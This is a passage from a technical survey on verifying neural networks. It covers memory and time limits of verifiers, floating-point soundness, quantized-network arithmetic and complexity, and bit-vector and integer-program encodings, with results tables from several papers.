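A study's total running times, if reported, can indicate whether time or memory stopped the unsolved runs. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 7,519 robustness queries. Each run had ten minutes, 448 GB of main memory and a GPU with 80 GB. The tool solved 5,785 queries and left 1,734 unsolved.

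On one vision transformer, the verifier left 249 of 500 queries unsolved, and memory can't have cut many of those runs short. All 500 runs together took 41.86 hours. Kaulen and his co-authors also simulated a version that stops runs predicted to fail. That version still solved the other 251 queries and took 1.94 hours in total, so the solved runs took at most 1.94 hours. The unsolved runs therefore took at least 39.9 hours, close to the 41.5 hours they would have taken if every one had run for the full ten minutes.

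The figures differ for Conv Big, a convolutional MNIST network. Eleven of its 929 queries remained unsolved. At ten minutes each, those eleven would have taken 1.83 hours, but all 929 took only 1.50 hours, so at least two of the eleven runs must have ended early. Kaulen and colleagues don't give a reason, but a memory failure is one possibility.

Time was the usual limit for alpha-beta-CROWN on this hardware. But the machines were well equipped, and the tool used settings its developers had chosen for the competition, where GPUs have at most 24 GB of memory. On a laptop, the same runs might exhaust memory first.

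### Software verifiers on neural network code

Software verifiers, a separate group of tools, do record memory failures. They analyse ordinary programs, so they can also analyse a neural network written in C. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs with known correct answers. The programs range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each run had four cores, 15 GB of memory and 900 seconds of processor time.

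| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Out of time | Out of memory | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | – | 80 | 340 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 539 | 211 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 243 | 292 | 180 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 482 | 58 | 313 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 292 | 265 | 318 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 754 | 1 | 109 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 390 | 152 | 361 |

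Of the 7,296 runs, 2,704 timed out and 1,059 ran out of memory. The true number of timeouts is higher because CBMC reports an error code when it runs out of time, so running out of memory accounts for at most 28% of the failures caused by time or memory limits. The balance depends heavily on the tool. Pinaka ran out of memory more often than it ran out of time, while UAutomizer ran out of memory once and timed out 754 times on the same programs.

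As memory failures disappeared in ESBMC, timeouts increased. Manino and colleagues ran each year's version from 2018 to 2026 on the benchmark. The 2018 version ran out of memory 342 times and timed out 301 times. By 2024, memory failures had fallen to 211 and timeouts had risen to 539. The 2026 version never ran out of memory, but it timed out 798 times and gave 114 correct answers, compared with 162 in 2024 and 231 in 2025.

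Low memory use can also be misleading. On one group of networks, ESBMC's memory use rose with network size, then dropped almost to zero for networks with more than about 6,000 parameters. ESBMC first executes the program symbolically to build a logical formula, then passes the formula to a solver, which typically needs more memory. Manino and his co-authors believe that on the larger networks ESBMC ran out of time before the solver started. With a longer time limit, some of these runs might have run out of memory instead.

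### Why software verifiers fail so much earlier

Software verifiers reach their limit on tiny networks. Two groups of programs in the benchmark come from earlier VNN-COMP queries on networks with 64 to 512 neurons, which Manino and colleagues place at the upper limit of what these tools can handle. One group has 296 queries about control tasks such as docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of them, and no other tool solved any. No tool solved any of the 35 queries in the other group, which are about how physical systems evolve.

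On synthetic networks, ESBMC reached its limit even sooner. In one test on networks with two hidden layers of 4 to 24 neurons, it solved 16 of 108 queries. Ten of those were on networks with four-neuron layers. On wider networks, it found some counterexamples but no proofs.

ESBMC can be compared fairly directly with dedicated verifiers on networks that encode logical formulas, much like those in the NP-completeness proof. It solved 16 of 96 queries on such networks, none with more than eight true-or-false variables, so the largest network it solved had at most 706 parameters. The 2026 competition included 100 networks of the same general design, with up to 100 variables and 35,000 parameters. alpha-beta-CROWN and three other dedicated tools solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

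One reason for the gap is that the two kinds of verifier handle arithmetic differently. A dedicated verifier usually treats a weighted sum as a single linear equation over real numbers, with no rounding. A software verifier has to reproduce the processor's rounding after each multiplication and each addition. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, so evaluating it once involves about 26,000 rounding steps.

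Those rounding steps can change whether a property holds. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit floating point it can. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at the slightly larger input 15.00000286 it is about 0.93749994. A proof over the real numbers that SoftSign never decreases is correct, but it does not hold for the program. Software verifiers are slower partly because they model this rounding.

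Dedicated tools also exploit the layered structure of a network. A general software verifier treats the network as loops, arrays and arithmetic, and must model how the program uses memory and what library functions return. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove even that two matrix-multiplication methods give the same result once the inputs were larger than 10 × 10 × 10. They plan to add linear bounds and branch and bound to software verifiers.

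Many failures were unrelated to scale. Almost a third of the inconclusive runs ended within seconds, often because a tool did not support a mathematical function or a standard C operation. 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 of the 912 programs. These runs are weak evidence of how much time or memory it takes to verify a network.

### What makes a query hard

The number of neurons can't explain why a verifier solves one query about a network but not another. Kaulen et al. tested a fully connected MNIST network, listed as 8×100, on 947 correctly classified images. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN solved 767 of these queries and failed on 180, although only the image changed between them.

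Their method for stopping hopeless runs uses measurements that are cheap to collect. Some are available before the search begins:

- the lead of the correct label over its closest rival on the original image
- the smallest lead that an attack could find by altering the image
- the lower bound from the first pass of bound propagation, and from a tighter pass where the tool has one
- the number of unstable ReLUs, which limits how deep the search tree can grow

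A small lead means the image is close to a decision boundary, where slightly looser bounds can prevent a proof. If the first lower bound is just below zero, a few splits may be enough to raise it above zero, but it usually takes many more if the bound is far below. During the search, the method also records the current bounds, the tree's depth, the number of branches and the share already proved.

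Every ten seconds, a statistical model trained on earlier runs estimates whether the query will finish in time. Among runs that lasted beyond the first check, it caught 84% of the timeouts and wrongly flagged 5% of the queries that would have finished, averaged over three verifiers. Stopping the flagged runs cut total running time by 64% and lost few solved queries. Kaulen and his co-authors trained a separate model for each benchmark and tool, so the results show that these measurements predict difficulty within a benchmark, but they don't provide a formula for comparing different networks.

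Input dimension matters because a verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. The lattice networks in the competition have only two inputs. Halving the range of each input ten times gives about a million boxes, which a GPU can bound in batches. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, or about 10⁹²⁵. This helps explain why a lattice network with 67 million parameters can be easier to verify than an image classifier with one million.

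A smaller input region can also make verification easier because it leaves fewer ReLUs unstable, as in the Reluplex experiments on ACAS Xu. In a benchmark about indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the pixels change only as much as that movement requires. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries, even though the networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs.

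Unstable ReLUs can make a query harder even when the network's function stays the same. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which some previously stable ReLUs are unstable. The competition used it to produce harder versions of old queries. SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 52 of the 120 queries in that benchmark, while alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120.

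### A larger network that is easier to verify

Training can outweigh both the size of the network and the size of the region. For another 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained convolutional CIFAR-10 classifiers with a method designed to make robustness proofs easier. He trained a standard and a wider version for each of two perturbation sizes, and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

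| Network | Change allowed per pixel | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |

The wider network trained for changes of 8/255 timed out on 132 images. The standard network trained for changes of 2/255 timed out on 658, although it is smaller and each pixel could change by only a quarter as much.

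Some of this difference comes from accuracy. If a network mislabels the original image, the verifier has a counterexample immediately, and the wider network mislabels far more images. Counting only correctly labelled images, the timeout rate is about 2.3% for the wider network and 7.9% for the standard one, so the wider network still times out less than a third as often. This is probably because training for a larger perturbation produces a network with tighter bounds but considerably lower accuracy.

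Width does affect the number of timeouts when the perturbation size and training method are the same. At 2/255, the wider network had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one, but at 8/255 the two had almost the same number. On TinyImageNet, with the same training method and perturbations of 1/255, widening the network raised the number of timeouts from 236 to 401.

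## What quantization changes in the problem, and what it leaves

Quantizing for verification can mean changing the verifier's arithmetic or the network's. An engineer can keep the network unchanged and run the verifier in lower precision, which uses fewer bytes for each bound and coefficient. An engineer can also round the network's weights and verify the result as an ordinary real-valued network. The most faithful approach is to verify the integer network exactly as the hardware runs it, with rounding and clipping after every layer. These approaches save different amounts of memory, and a property proved under one can be false under another.

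### Running the verifier in lower precision

A bound takes eight bytes in 64-bit floating point, four in 32-bit and two in 16-bit, so each step down halves the memory needed for every array the verifier computes. In the largest MNIST run described earlier, alpha-beta-CROWN's memory use peaked at about 1.5 GB, and almost none of that was weights. Halving the size of each number would save about 0.75 GB, or let the GPU bound twice as many subproblems at once.

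The danger is that the verifier rounds one of its own bounds in the wrong direction. Take the output

y = 0.5 − (16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216),

which equals −0.5. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, too few to tell 16,777,217 from 16,777,216. The bracket therefore comes out as 0 and y as 0.5, and a verifier that trusted this result would report y > 0 as proved.

A verifier can stay sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It can then establish only that the first sum lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, which puts y between −1.5 and 0.5, a correct range but too wide to prove anything.

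*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) gave an efficient way to find inputs that expose false proofs caused by floating-point error in two verifiers. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, Gurobi works with only about 16 decimal digits, so adding 10⁻⁷ to 10¹⁰ leaves 10¹⁰ unchanged. PyTorch's documentation warns that in 16-bit computations, some GPUs may reduce intermediate sums to half precision, which can produce an infinite value even when the correct result would have fitted. A lower bound that overflowed to plus infinity would pass any test for being above zero.

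*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured what is lost by handling rounding soundly. One of the tools it tested was GPUPoly, an incomplete bound-propagation verifier that accounts for rounding in both the network's computation and its own. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust.

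| Dataset | 64-bit verifier, 64-bit network | 64-bit verifier, 32-bit network | 32-bit verifier, 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of proofs when everything was in 64 bits, but GPUPoly proved almost nothing outside MNIST when everything was in 32 bits. The middle column leaves out some of the network's 32-bit rounding, so it slightly overstates what the tool can prove.

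Much of the loss occurs because GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances compound through the layers. Murray's own method adds a single error term to the final comparison between output scores. On the same 32-bit networks, its best version kept at least 98.3% of its real-arithmetic results on four datasets and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. But the method computes its bounds in 64-bit numbers and exact fractions, so these results show that a verifier can handle a low-precision network, not that the verifier itself can run in low precision.

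Neither method proved anything about networks that run in 16-bit floating point. For CIFAR-10, this is because the standard error formula works only if the number of inputs to add up, multiplied by the maximum relative error of each operation, is below 1. An image has 3,072 inputs and each 16-bit operation can have a relative error of up to 1/2,048, so the product is 1.5.

### The arithmetic of a quantized neuron

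Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, set out the arithmetic that PyTorch uses. The weights, inputs and outputs of a layer have scales s_w, s_x and s_y, and zero points z_w, z_x and z_y, the integers that stand for the real number 0. A neuron with integer weights wᵢ, integer inputs xᵢ and bias b then computes its output in four steps:

1. Multiply and add integers: S = Σ (wᵢ − z_w)(xᵢ − z_x).
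2. Rescale to the output's units: v = z_y + (s_w · s_x / s_y) · S + b.
3. Round v to the nearest integer.
4. Clip the result to the available range, for example 0 to 255.

A ReLU replaces any value below z_y with z_y. Clipping also imposes a lower limit, so PyTorch can merge the two by raising that limit to z_y.

For example, suppose a neuron has weights 0.42 and −0.37, no bias and all zero points at 0. With a step of 0.1, the weights become the integers 4 and −4. For inputs 3 and 2, the original neuron gives 0.42 × 3 − 0.37 × 2 = 0.52. The integer sum is 4 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 4, which is 0.4 when multiplied by the step.

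The hardware still has to store that result as a low-bit integer. Suppose the inputs have a step of 1, and the output has a step of 0.3 and three bits, so it can be any integer from 0 to 7. Rescaling 4 gives 4 × 0.1/0.3 = 1.33, which rounds to 1 and stands for 0.3. The same neuron now has three different outputs, depending on which network the verifier analyzes:

| Inputs | Original | Rounded weights, real arithmetic | Integer network |
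|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 2 | 3.04 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

For inputs 5 and 5, the rounded weights cancel exactly. For 9 and 2, the rescaled value is 9.33, which rounds to 9 and clips to 7.

### Which network the proof is about

The easiest approach is to round the weights and then verify the network in real arithmetic, because any existing verifier can do this. But the proof then applies to the network in the middle column of the table, which has rounded weights but still computes in real arithmetic. That network satisfies the property that the output for inputs 3 and 2 exceeds 0.35, but the integer network does not. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, conclude that verifying the real-valued network gives no formal guarantee for the quantized one.

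Real arithmetic is a much better model of a 32-bit floating-point network than of a quantized one. Murray searched for counterexamples to proofs from a robustness checker that computes in exact fractions and assumes that the network does too. When three image classifiers ran in 32-bit arithmetic, the search found false proofs only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. It found none for ordinary test images at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii at which it found false proofs rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. Real arithmetic becomes a less accurate model as the network's arithmetic gets coarser, and 8-bit integer arithmetic is coarser than either of these formats.

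That protection holds only for networks nobody has tampered with. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a neuron that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 to an MNIST classifier. The neuron outputs 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit, and its output determines whether the network misclassifies images. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64 bits and 0.11% in 32 bits. They tested ten verifier set-ups on networks sabotaged to fail at a precision other than the verifier's own, and none detected the sabotage reliably. In other versions, the trigger was the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can vary with the library, the processor and the batch size.

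Exact integer verification avoids this difficulty. If the register is wide enough, integer sums are exact in any order, so rounding happens only when a neuron rescales its result. A quantized ACAS Xu network would round 305 times per evaluation, once per neuron, instead of about 26,000 times in floating point. Szász and colleagues name fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold in deployment.

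The proof still depends on modelling the right integer arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues analyze a simpler scheme than PyTorch's. Each neuron in their scheme divides its sum by a power of two and always rounds down, so a sum of 7 divided by 4 gives 1, whereas rounding to nearest would give 2. Huang and colleagues present their tool, EQV, as the first formal verifier to reproduce exactly the scheme that popular frameworks use.

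### What does not shrink

Quantization doesn't change the number of neurons, or therefore the number of weighted sums. Storing weights in fewer bits also doesn't shrink a solver's matrix if the solver stores every coefficient at a fixed width. Marabou's Python interface takes the coefficients of an equation as floating-point numbers, and Gurobi computes in 64-bit numbers. A weight of 4 that takes one byte on a microcontroller becomes 4.0 and takes eight bytes in a solver that stores coefficients as 64-bit numbers.

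Representing the integer network exactly makes the problem larger. If k is the rounded value of v, then

k − v ≤ 0.5 and v − k < 0.5.

Huang and colleagues substitute the whole weighted sum for v in both inequalities, so every weight appears twice. Clipping requires one maximum and one minimum, each encoded with two 0-or-1 variables and six constraints. Even with the ReLU merged into the clipping, a neuron needs seven variables and 14 constraints, compared with three variables and four constraints per ReLU in the real-valued mixed-integer encoding given earlier.

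For the image classifier with 3.96 million weights, this gives 29,526 variables and 57,484 constraints if the output layer is also rounded and clipped. The real-valued encoding has 13,082 variables and 16,394 constraints. The table shows that little of the fourfold saving in weights carries over to the verifier. It does not account for weights that round to zero. The dense figure is for Marabou's encoding, which has 8,202 equations instead of 16,394 constraints.

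| Item | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 16 MB | 4 MB |
| Marabou's matrix in real arithmetic, if stored densely | 858 MB | 858 MB |
| Solver's matrix in real arithmetic, sparse | 48 MB | 48 MB |
| Solver's matrix with exact rounding and clipping, sparse | – | 96 MB |
| GPU slopes and bounds for 4,096 subproblems | 402 MB | 402 MB |

The exact integer program takes twice as much space as the real-valued one, because each weight appears in two inequalities. An encoder could avoid most of the duplication by giving the weighted sum its own variable and equation. Huang and colleagues chose not to, because they found programs with only integer variables easier to solve.

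On a GPU, 8-bit weights would save 12 MB out of roughly 418 MB, or about 3%. The saving would be even smaller on the six-layer MNIST network that Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured. Bound propagation also multiplies the weights by real-valued coefficients, so the GPU may have to convert them back to floating point.

Clipping can even add slopes. Huang and colleagues let bound propagation handle it by rewriting it as two ReLUs. With limits of 0 and 7, the clipped value of k is

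7 − max(0, 7 − max(0, k)).

If k is 9, the inner maximum is 9, the outer maximum is 0 and the result is 7. A neuron that had one ReLU now has two. If the bounds leave both ReLUs unstable, a verifier that keeps slopes for unstable ReLUs needs twice as many slopes. Rounding adds no ReLUs, but it makes each value uncertain by up to half a step in either direction, which loosens the bounds on later layers.

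### What happens to the search

Fixing every phase reduces a real-valued ReLU network to a linear program, but not an integer one. Even when the example neuron is known to lie strictly between its lower and upper limits, its output still climbs in steps as the inputs grow, and an 8-bit output can have 256 levels. Henzinger and colleagues point out that these flat steps make linear-programming methods very inefficient, even though the same methods work well for real-valued networks. An integer-programming solver has to keep branching on the rounded values after every phase is fixed.

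Huang and colleagues' encoding is mathematically exact, but the solver that works on it computes in floating point, so numerical errors are also possible. Solvers generally don't accept strict inequalities, so the encoding replaces v − k < 0.5 with v − k ≤ 0.5 − ε for a small constant ε. A safe ε exists because S is an integer, so v moves in fixed steps. In the example neuron those steps are 1/3, and any positive ε up to 1/6 gives exactly the right answers. But the encoding of a maximum also contains a very large constant M, and Gurobi warns that models with very large or very small values are prone to numerical trouble. A solver that works bit by bit doesn't have this weakness.

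### What can shrink

Rounding turns small weights into zeros, which a sparse solver doesn't have to store. With a step of 0.1, every weight between −0.05 and 0.05 becomes zero. The share of weights that become zero depends mainly on the number of bits. If the weights follow a bell curve and the scale extends to four standard deviations, about 1% become zero at 8 bits, 23% at 4 bits and 50% at 3 bits. The classifier's sparse matrix would then barely change at 8 bits and would shrink from 48 MB to about 37 MB at 4 bits. The dense matrix would stay the same size, as it does with pruned weights, unless a neuron lost all its incoming or all its outgoing weights.

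Quantization also makes coefficients repeat. A neuron in the classifier's first hidden layer sends its value to 1,024 neurons in the next, but an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so many of those 1,024 products must be identical. Henzinger and colleagues also reuse products that differ only by a sign or a power of two. Once the solver has computed 3x, for example, it gets 6x by shifting the binary digits one place. Ignoring sign, every nonzero 8-bit weight is an odd number from 1 to 127 times a power of two, so 64 multiplications are enough for all 1,024 connections. This helps a bit-vector solver, which has to build a circuit for each multiplication, but a linear solver still stores one coefficient per connection.

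Quantization may help most by giving every value a known, finite range. A clipped neuron can't exceed its upper limit however deep the network is, so interval bounds can't keep growing from layer to layer as they can in a ReLU network. Finite ranges also let a bit-vector encoding represent each integer as a short list of true-or-false variables, which a SAT solver can work on directly.

Tighter ranges mean fewer such variables. For a neuron with n inputs, where weights and inputs have b bits, Henzinger and colleagues give 2b + log₂ n + 1 as a number of bits that is always enough for the sum. With b = 4 and n = 2, that is 10 bits. But if the inputs of the example neuron range from 0 to 15, the sum 4x₁ − 4x₂ stays between −60 and 60, and 7 bits are enough. For 8-bit values and 1,024 inputs, the formula gives 27 bits, so a good range analysis can save more bits.

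With very few inputs, a finite range makes exhaustive testing possible. Five 8-bit inputs have 256⁵, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. If a GPU could evaluate 100 million of them per second on a network the size of ACAS Xu, it would finish in about three hours, and the result would be a proof. Such a network would be crude, since it could distinguish only 256 distances to the other aircraft. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for images. Even if each of 784 pixels can only stay the same or move one level up or down, there are about 10³⁷⁴ combinations.

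### Two complexity results that seem to conflict

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is a bit-vector formula. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger. Verifying real-valued networks is NP-complete, so quantization seems to make the problem fundamentally harder.

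The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into networks. Take the statement "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ", where both are 0 or 1. The construction gives each neuron one bit for every possible value of x, so here a neuron holds two bits:

- The neuron for x outputs the constant 01, which lists the value of x in the two cases.
- The neuron for y outputs any two bits that the network's input selects. They specify which y to choose in each case.
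- The property compares the two outputs bit by bit and asks whether they differ everywhere.

The input 10 achieves this, so the statement is true. With k "for every" variables, there are 2ᵏ cases, and each neuron needs 2ᵏ bits. With thirty such variables, each neuron needs more than a billion bits.

The result therefore needs two assumptions. The problem must state the bit width as an ordinary number, so that ten digits can stand for a width of over a billion. The property must also be a formula that can combine whole bit-vectors with "and", "or" and "not". The result needs no restriction on the network's inputs. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that such formulas can express more than the combinations of linear inequalities that most verification queries use.

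In May 2026, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separated these assumptions:

| What the verifier receives | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Network with exact rational weights | NP-complete | – |
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational network and a fixed-point bit width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
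| Rational network and a floating-point format of any size | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

For a network that is already quantized, the problem is in NP because a counterexample is a short list of low-bit integers, and running the network is enough to check it. In the real-valued case, the certificate was a list of phases instead. The problem is also NP-hard, by the same translation of 3-SAT as before. That translation uses only the constants 0, ½ and 1, so it still works after rounding.

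The PSPACE result applies when the bit width is a separate input, since writing out a counterexample could then take exponentially many bits. Alsmann and colleagues avoid this for fixed-point numbers by using an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one binary digit at a time, starting with the least significant. It stores only the carries, the ReLU phases and some information about rounding. Floating-point addition first has to align numbers of different magnitudes, which could require storing exponentially many digits. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether the floating-point case is harder than PSPACE or only harder to analyze.

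The two papers also disagree about the source of the extra difficulty. Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the quantized network, because checking a bit-vector formula alone is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer language for properties. Their own table supports neither explanation by itself, because the problem reaches PSPACE only when bit-vector properties are combined with a separate bit width. It stays in NP for bit-vector properties when the network is already quantized, and for a separate bit width when the properties are linear. This last result is the least secure in the table, because its short proof relies on a theorem about exact linear programs and doesn't explain how rounding inside the network affects the result.

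### Why neither result settles the 8-bit case

At 8 bits, the PSPACE construction can encode only eight cases, enough for three universally quantified ("for every") variables. It therefore gives no reason to think that an 8-bit network is harder to verify than a real-valued one.

The NP-completeness result is closer to practice, but it also assumes that the number format can grow. The translation of 3-SAT adds up all the clauses in one neuron, so n clauses require about log₂ n bits before the binary point. An 8-bit signed number with one fractional bit reaches only 63.5, which limits the construction to 63 clauses. This limit seems easy to avoid by combining the clauses in pairs with max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1 and keeps every value small. Verification of 8-bit networks would then still be NP-hard as the number of neurons grows.

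Alsmann and colleagues' theorems don't fully justify their conclusion that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead compared to real-valued solvers. Any two NP-complete problems can be translated into each other in polynomial time, but the translation may make the problem much larger, and the best algorithms for the two may take very different amounts of time. A real-valued verifier can decide a whole combination of phases with one linear program, but rounding makes this impossible for quantized networks.

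Worst-case results also describe how difficulty grows over an unlimited family of networks, whereas an engineer needs to verify one property of one network. The ACAS Xu networks and the competition's vision transformers belong to the same broad class of hard problems, but alpha-beta-CROWN solved every ACAS Xu query and failed on many of the vision transformer queries. Whether a particular 8-bit network is easier or harder to verify than its original depends on how many neurons the bounds settle and how well the solver handles rounding, so finding out requires solver experiments.

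## Exact verification of low-bit networks with bit-vectors and integer programs

To verify a low-bit network exactly, a tool has to model every rounding and clipping step. A bit-vector encoding does this by turning the integer arithmetic into a logical formula over single bits, which a SAT solver can check. An integer program describes rounding and clipping with linear inequalities over whole numbers, which a solver such as Gurobi can handle. The experiments below date from 2020 to 2024, so they don't show the current limits of either approach.

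### From arithmetic to clauses

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete method for verifying networks with several bits per value. The method builds a formula that requires the input to lie in the region, every neuron to follow the integer arithmetic, and the output to violate the property. Any values that satisfy the formula are a real counterexample.

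The solver translates the formula into a circuit of logic gates. The circuit multiplies two numbers the way people do on paper, multiplying each digit of one by each digit of the other. Two 8-bit numbers have 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of digits, and each pair takes one AND gate because the product of two binary digits is 1 only if both are 1. The gates produce eight shifted rows of digits, and adding up the rows takes about 56 one-bit adders.

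A SAT solver works on clauses, which are lists of simple conditions joined by "or". The gate c = a AND b becomes three clauses:

- a or not c
- b or not c
- c or not a or not b

A one-bit adder, which adds two digits and a carry, takes 14 clauses. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, so its products need 832,000 AND gates, not counting adders. With the adders for the products and the weighted sums included, the formula has about 16 million clauses.

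The weights are constants, but that count treats them as unknowns. The weight 6 is 110 in binary, so 6x equals 4x + 2x. Multiplying by 2 or 4 only shifts the digits, so the product takes one addition and no AND gates. If half of a weight's eight digits are ones, the product takes three additions instead of seven.

Bounds shrink the formula further. If a pixel can only be 100, 101 or 102, the first six of its eight binary digits are always 011001, and only the last two are unknown. The number of fixed digits depends on where the range lies, since a pixel that can be 127, 128 or 129 has no fixed digits. Tighter bounds on a weighted sum also let the encoder use fewer digits for it.

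The table gives rough sizes for an 8-bit ACAS Xu network. These estimates use four bytes for each variable in a clause and exclude clipping and the solver's bookkeeping.

| Encoding | One-bit adders | Clauses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as unknowns | 962,000 | 16 million | 215 MB |
| Weights as constants | 546,000 | 7.6 million | 110 MB |
| Constant weights, and bounds that limit every neuron to 4 bits | 338,000 | 4.7 million | 70 MB |

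The formula grows in proportion to the number of weights, because each weight needs its own multiplication and its own term in a sum. It grows faster than linearly with bit width, because multiplying by a wider weight takes more additions and each addition involves more bits. Going from 8 to 16 bits would make the formula about 3.5 times as large.

For the image classifier with 3.96 million weights, the same calculation gives about 33 GB at 8 bits with constant weights. Reusing repeated products, as described in the previous section, would reduce this to about 14 GB. A laptop with 16 GB could run out of memory before the search began or soon after. The exact integer program for the same network takes only 96 MB in sparse form.

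### The first experiments

The main test network was an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. Giacobbe et al. trained it once and then quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. The queries covered 300 test images in which each pixel could change by 1 or 2 levels out of 255. Each query had a time limit of 16 hours.

The order of the additions greatly affected solving time. A neuron in the first hidden layer adds up 784 products. Hardware usually adds them one after another, in a chain of 784 steps. Giacobbe and colleagues added them in pairs, then added the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten levels. With integers, both orders give the same result. The table shows median solving times with Boolector, a solver for bit-vector formulas.

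| Bit width | Added one after another | Added in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
| 7 | Timed out | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | Timed out | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | Timed out | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | Timed out | 8 h 58 min |

From 6 to 10 bits, the formula grew less than threefold, but the median time grew thirtyfold. The larger formula alone doesn't explain how much harder the search became.

Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits. Z3 and Yices2 ran out of time, and CVC4 ran out of memory. The machine had 64 GB of memory and a 128 GB swap file, but it ran 14 solvers at once. An equal share for each solver would have been 4.6 GB of memory, or about 14 GB with swap, so CVC4's failure doesn't show that the query needed 64 GB.

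Giacobbe and colleagues report that Boolector finished every query when it added terms in pairs. But one of their comparisons covers only the 244 images they could check at every bit width within the time limit, which suggests that some runs timed out.

On a larger convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, Boolector at 6 bits proved 99% of the tested images robust, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out.

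Bit-vector formulas can also express properties that compare two runs of a network. Another test examined how far a network's prediction of a student's mathematics score could change if only the student's gender changed. The formula contains two copies of the network, so it is about twice as large as one for a single run.

### Smaller formulas

Henzinger and colleagues built on this encoding by reusing products, shortening sums and simplifying clipping. Each clipped neuron normally needs two checks, one for whether its value is below zero and one for whether it is above the upper limit. If interval arithmetic shows that the value is never above zero, the encoder replaces the neuron with the constant 0. If the value can cross only one of the limits, the encoder needs only the check for that limit.

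The tests used a 6-bit MNIST classifier and a similar one for images of clothing, and ran on a machine with 64 GB of memory. Both versions in the table use Boolector with CaDiCaL as the SAT solver.

| Largest change per pixel | MNIST, earlier encoding | MNIST, improved | Clothing, earlier encoding | Clothing, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 44 of 87 | 76 of 87 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 | 7 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
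| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 | 1 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 | 0 of 44 | 18 of 44 |

On the MNIST queries that each version solved, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. The earlier encoding solved 115 of the 391 MNIST queries with the SAT solver CaDiCaL, but only 63 with Lingeling, an older solver.

Most of the gain came from interval arithmetic and simplified clipping. The full method solved 318 MNIST queries. It solved 316 without the reuse of products, 315 without the shorter sums, and only 88 without the simplified clipping, which is fewer than the earlier encoding solved. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that reusing products and shortening sums, although they make the formula smaller, tie variables together in ways that hinder Boolector's quick initial search for a solution.

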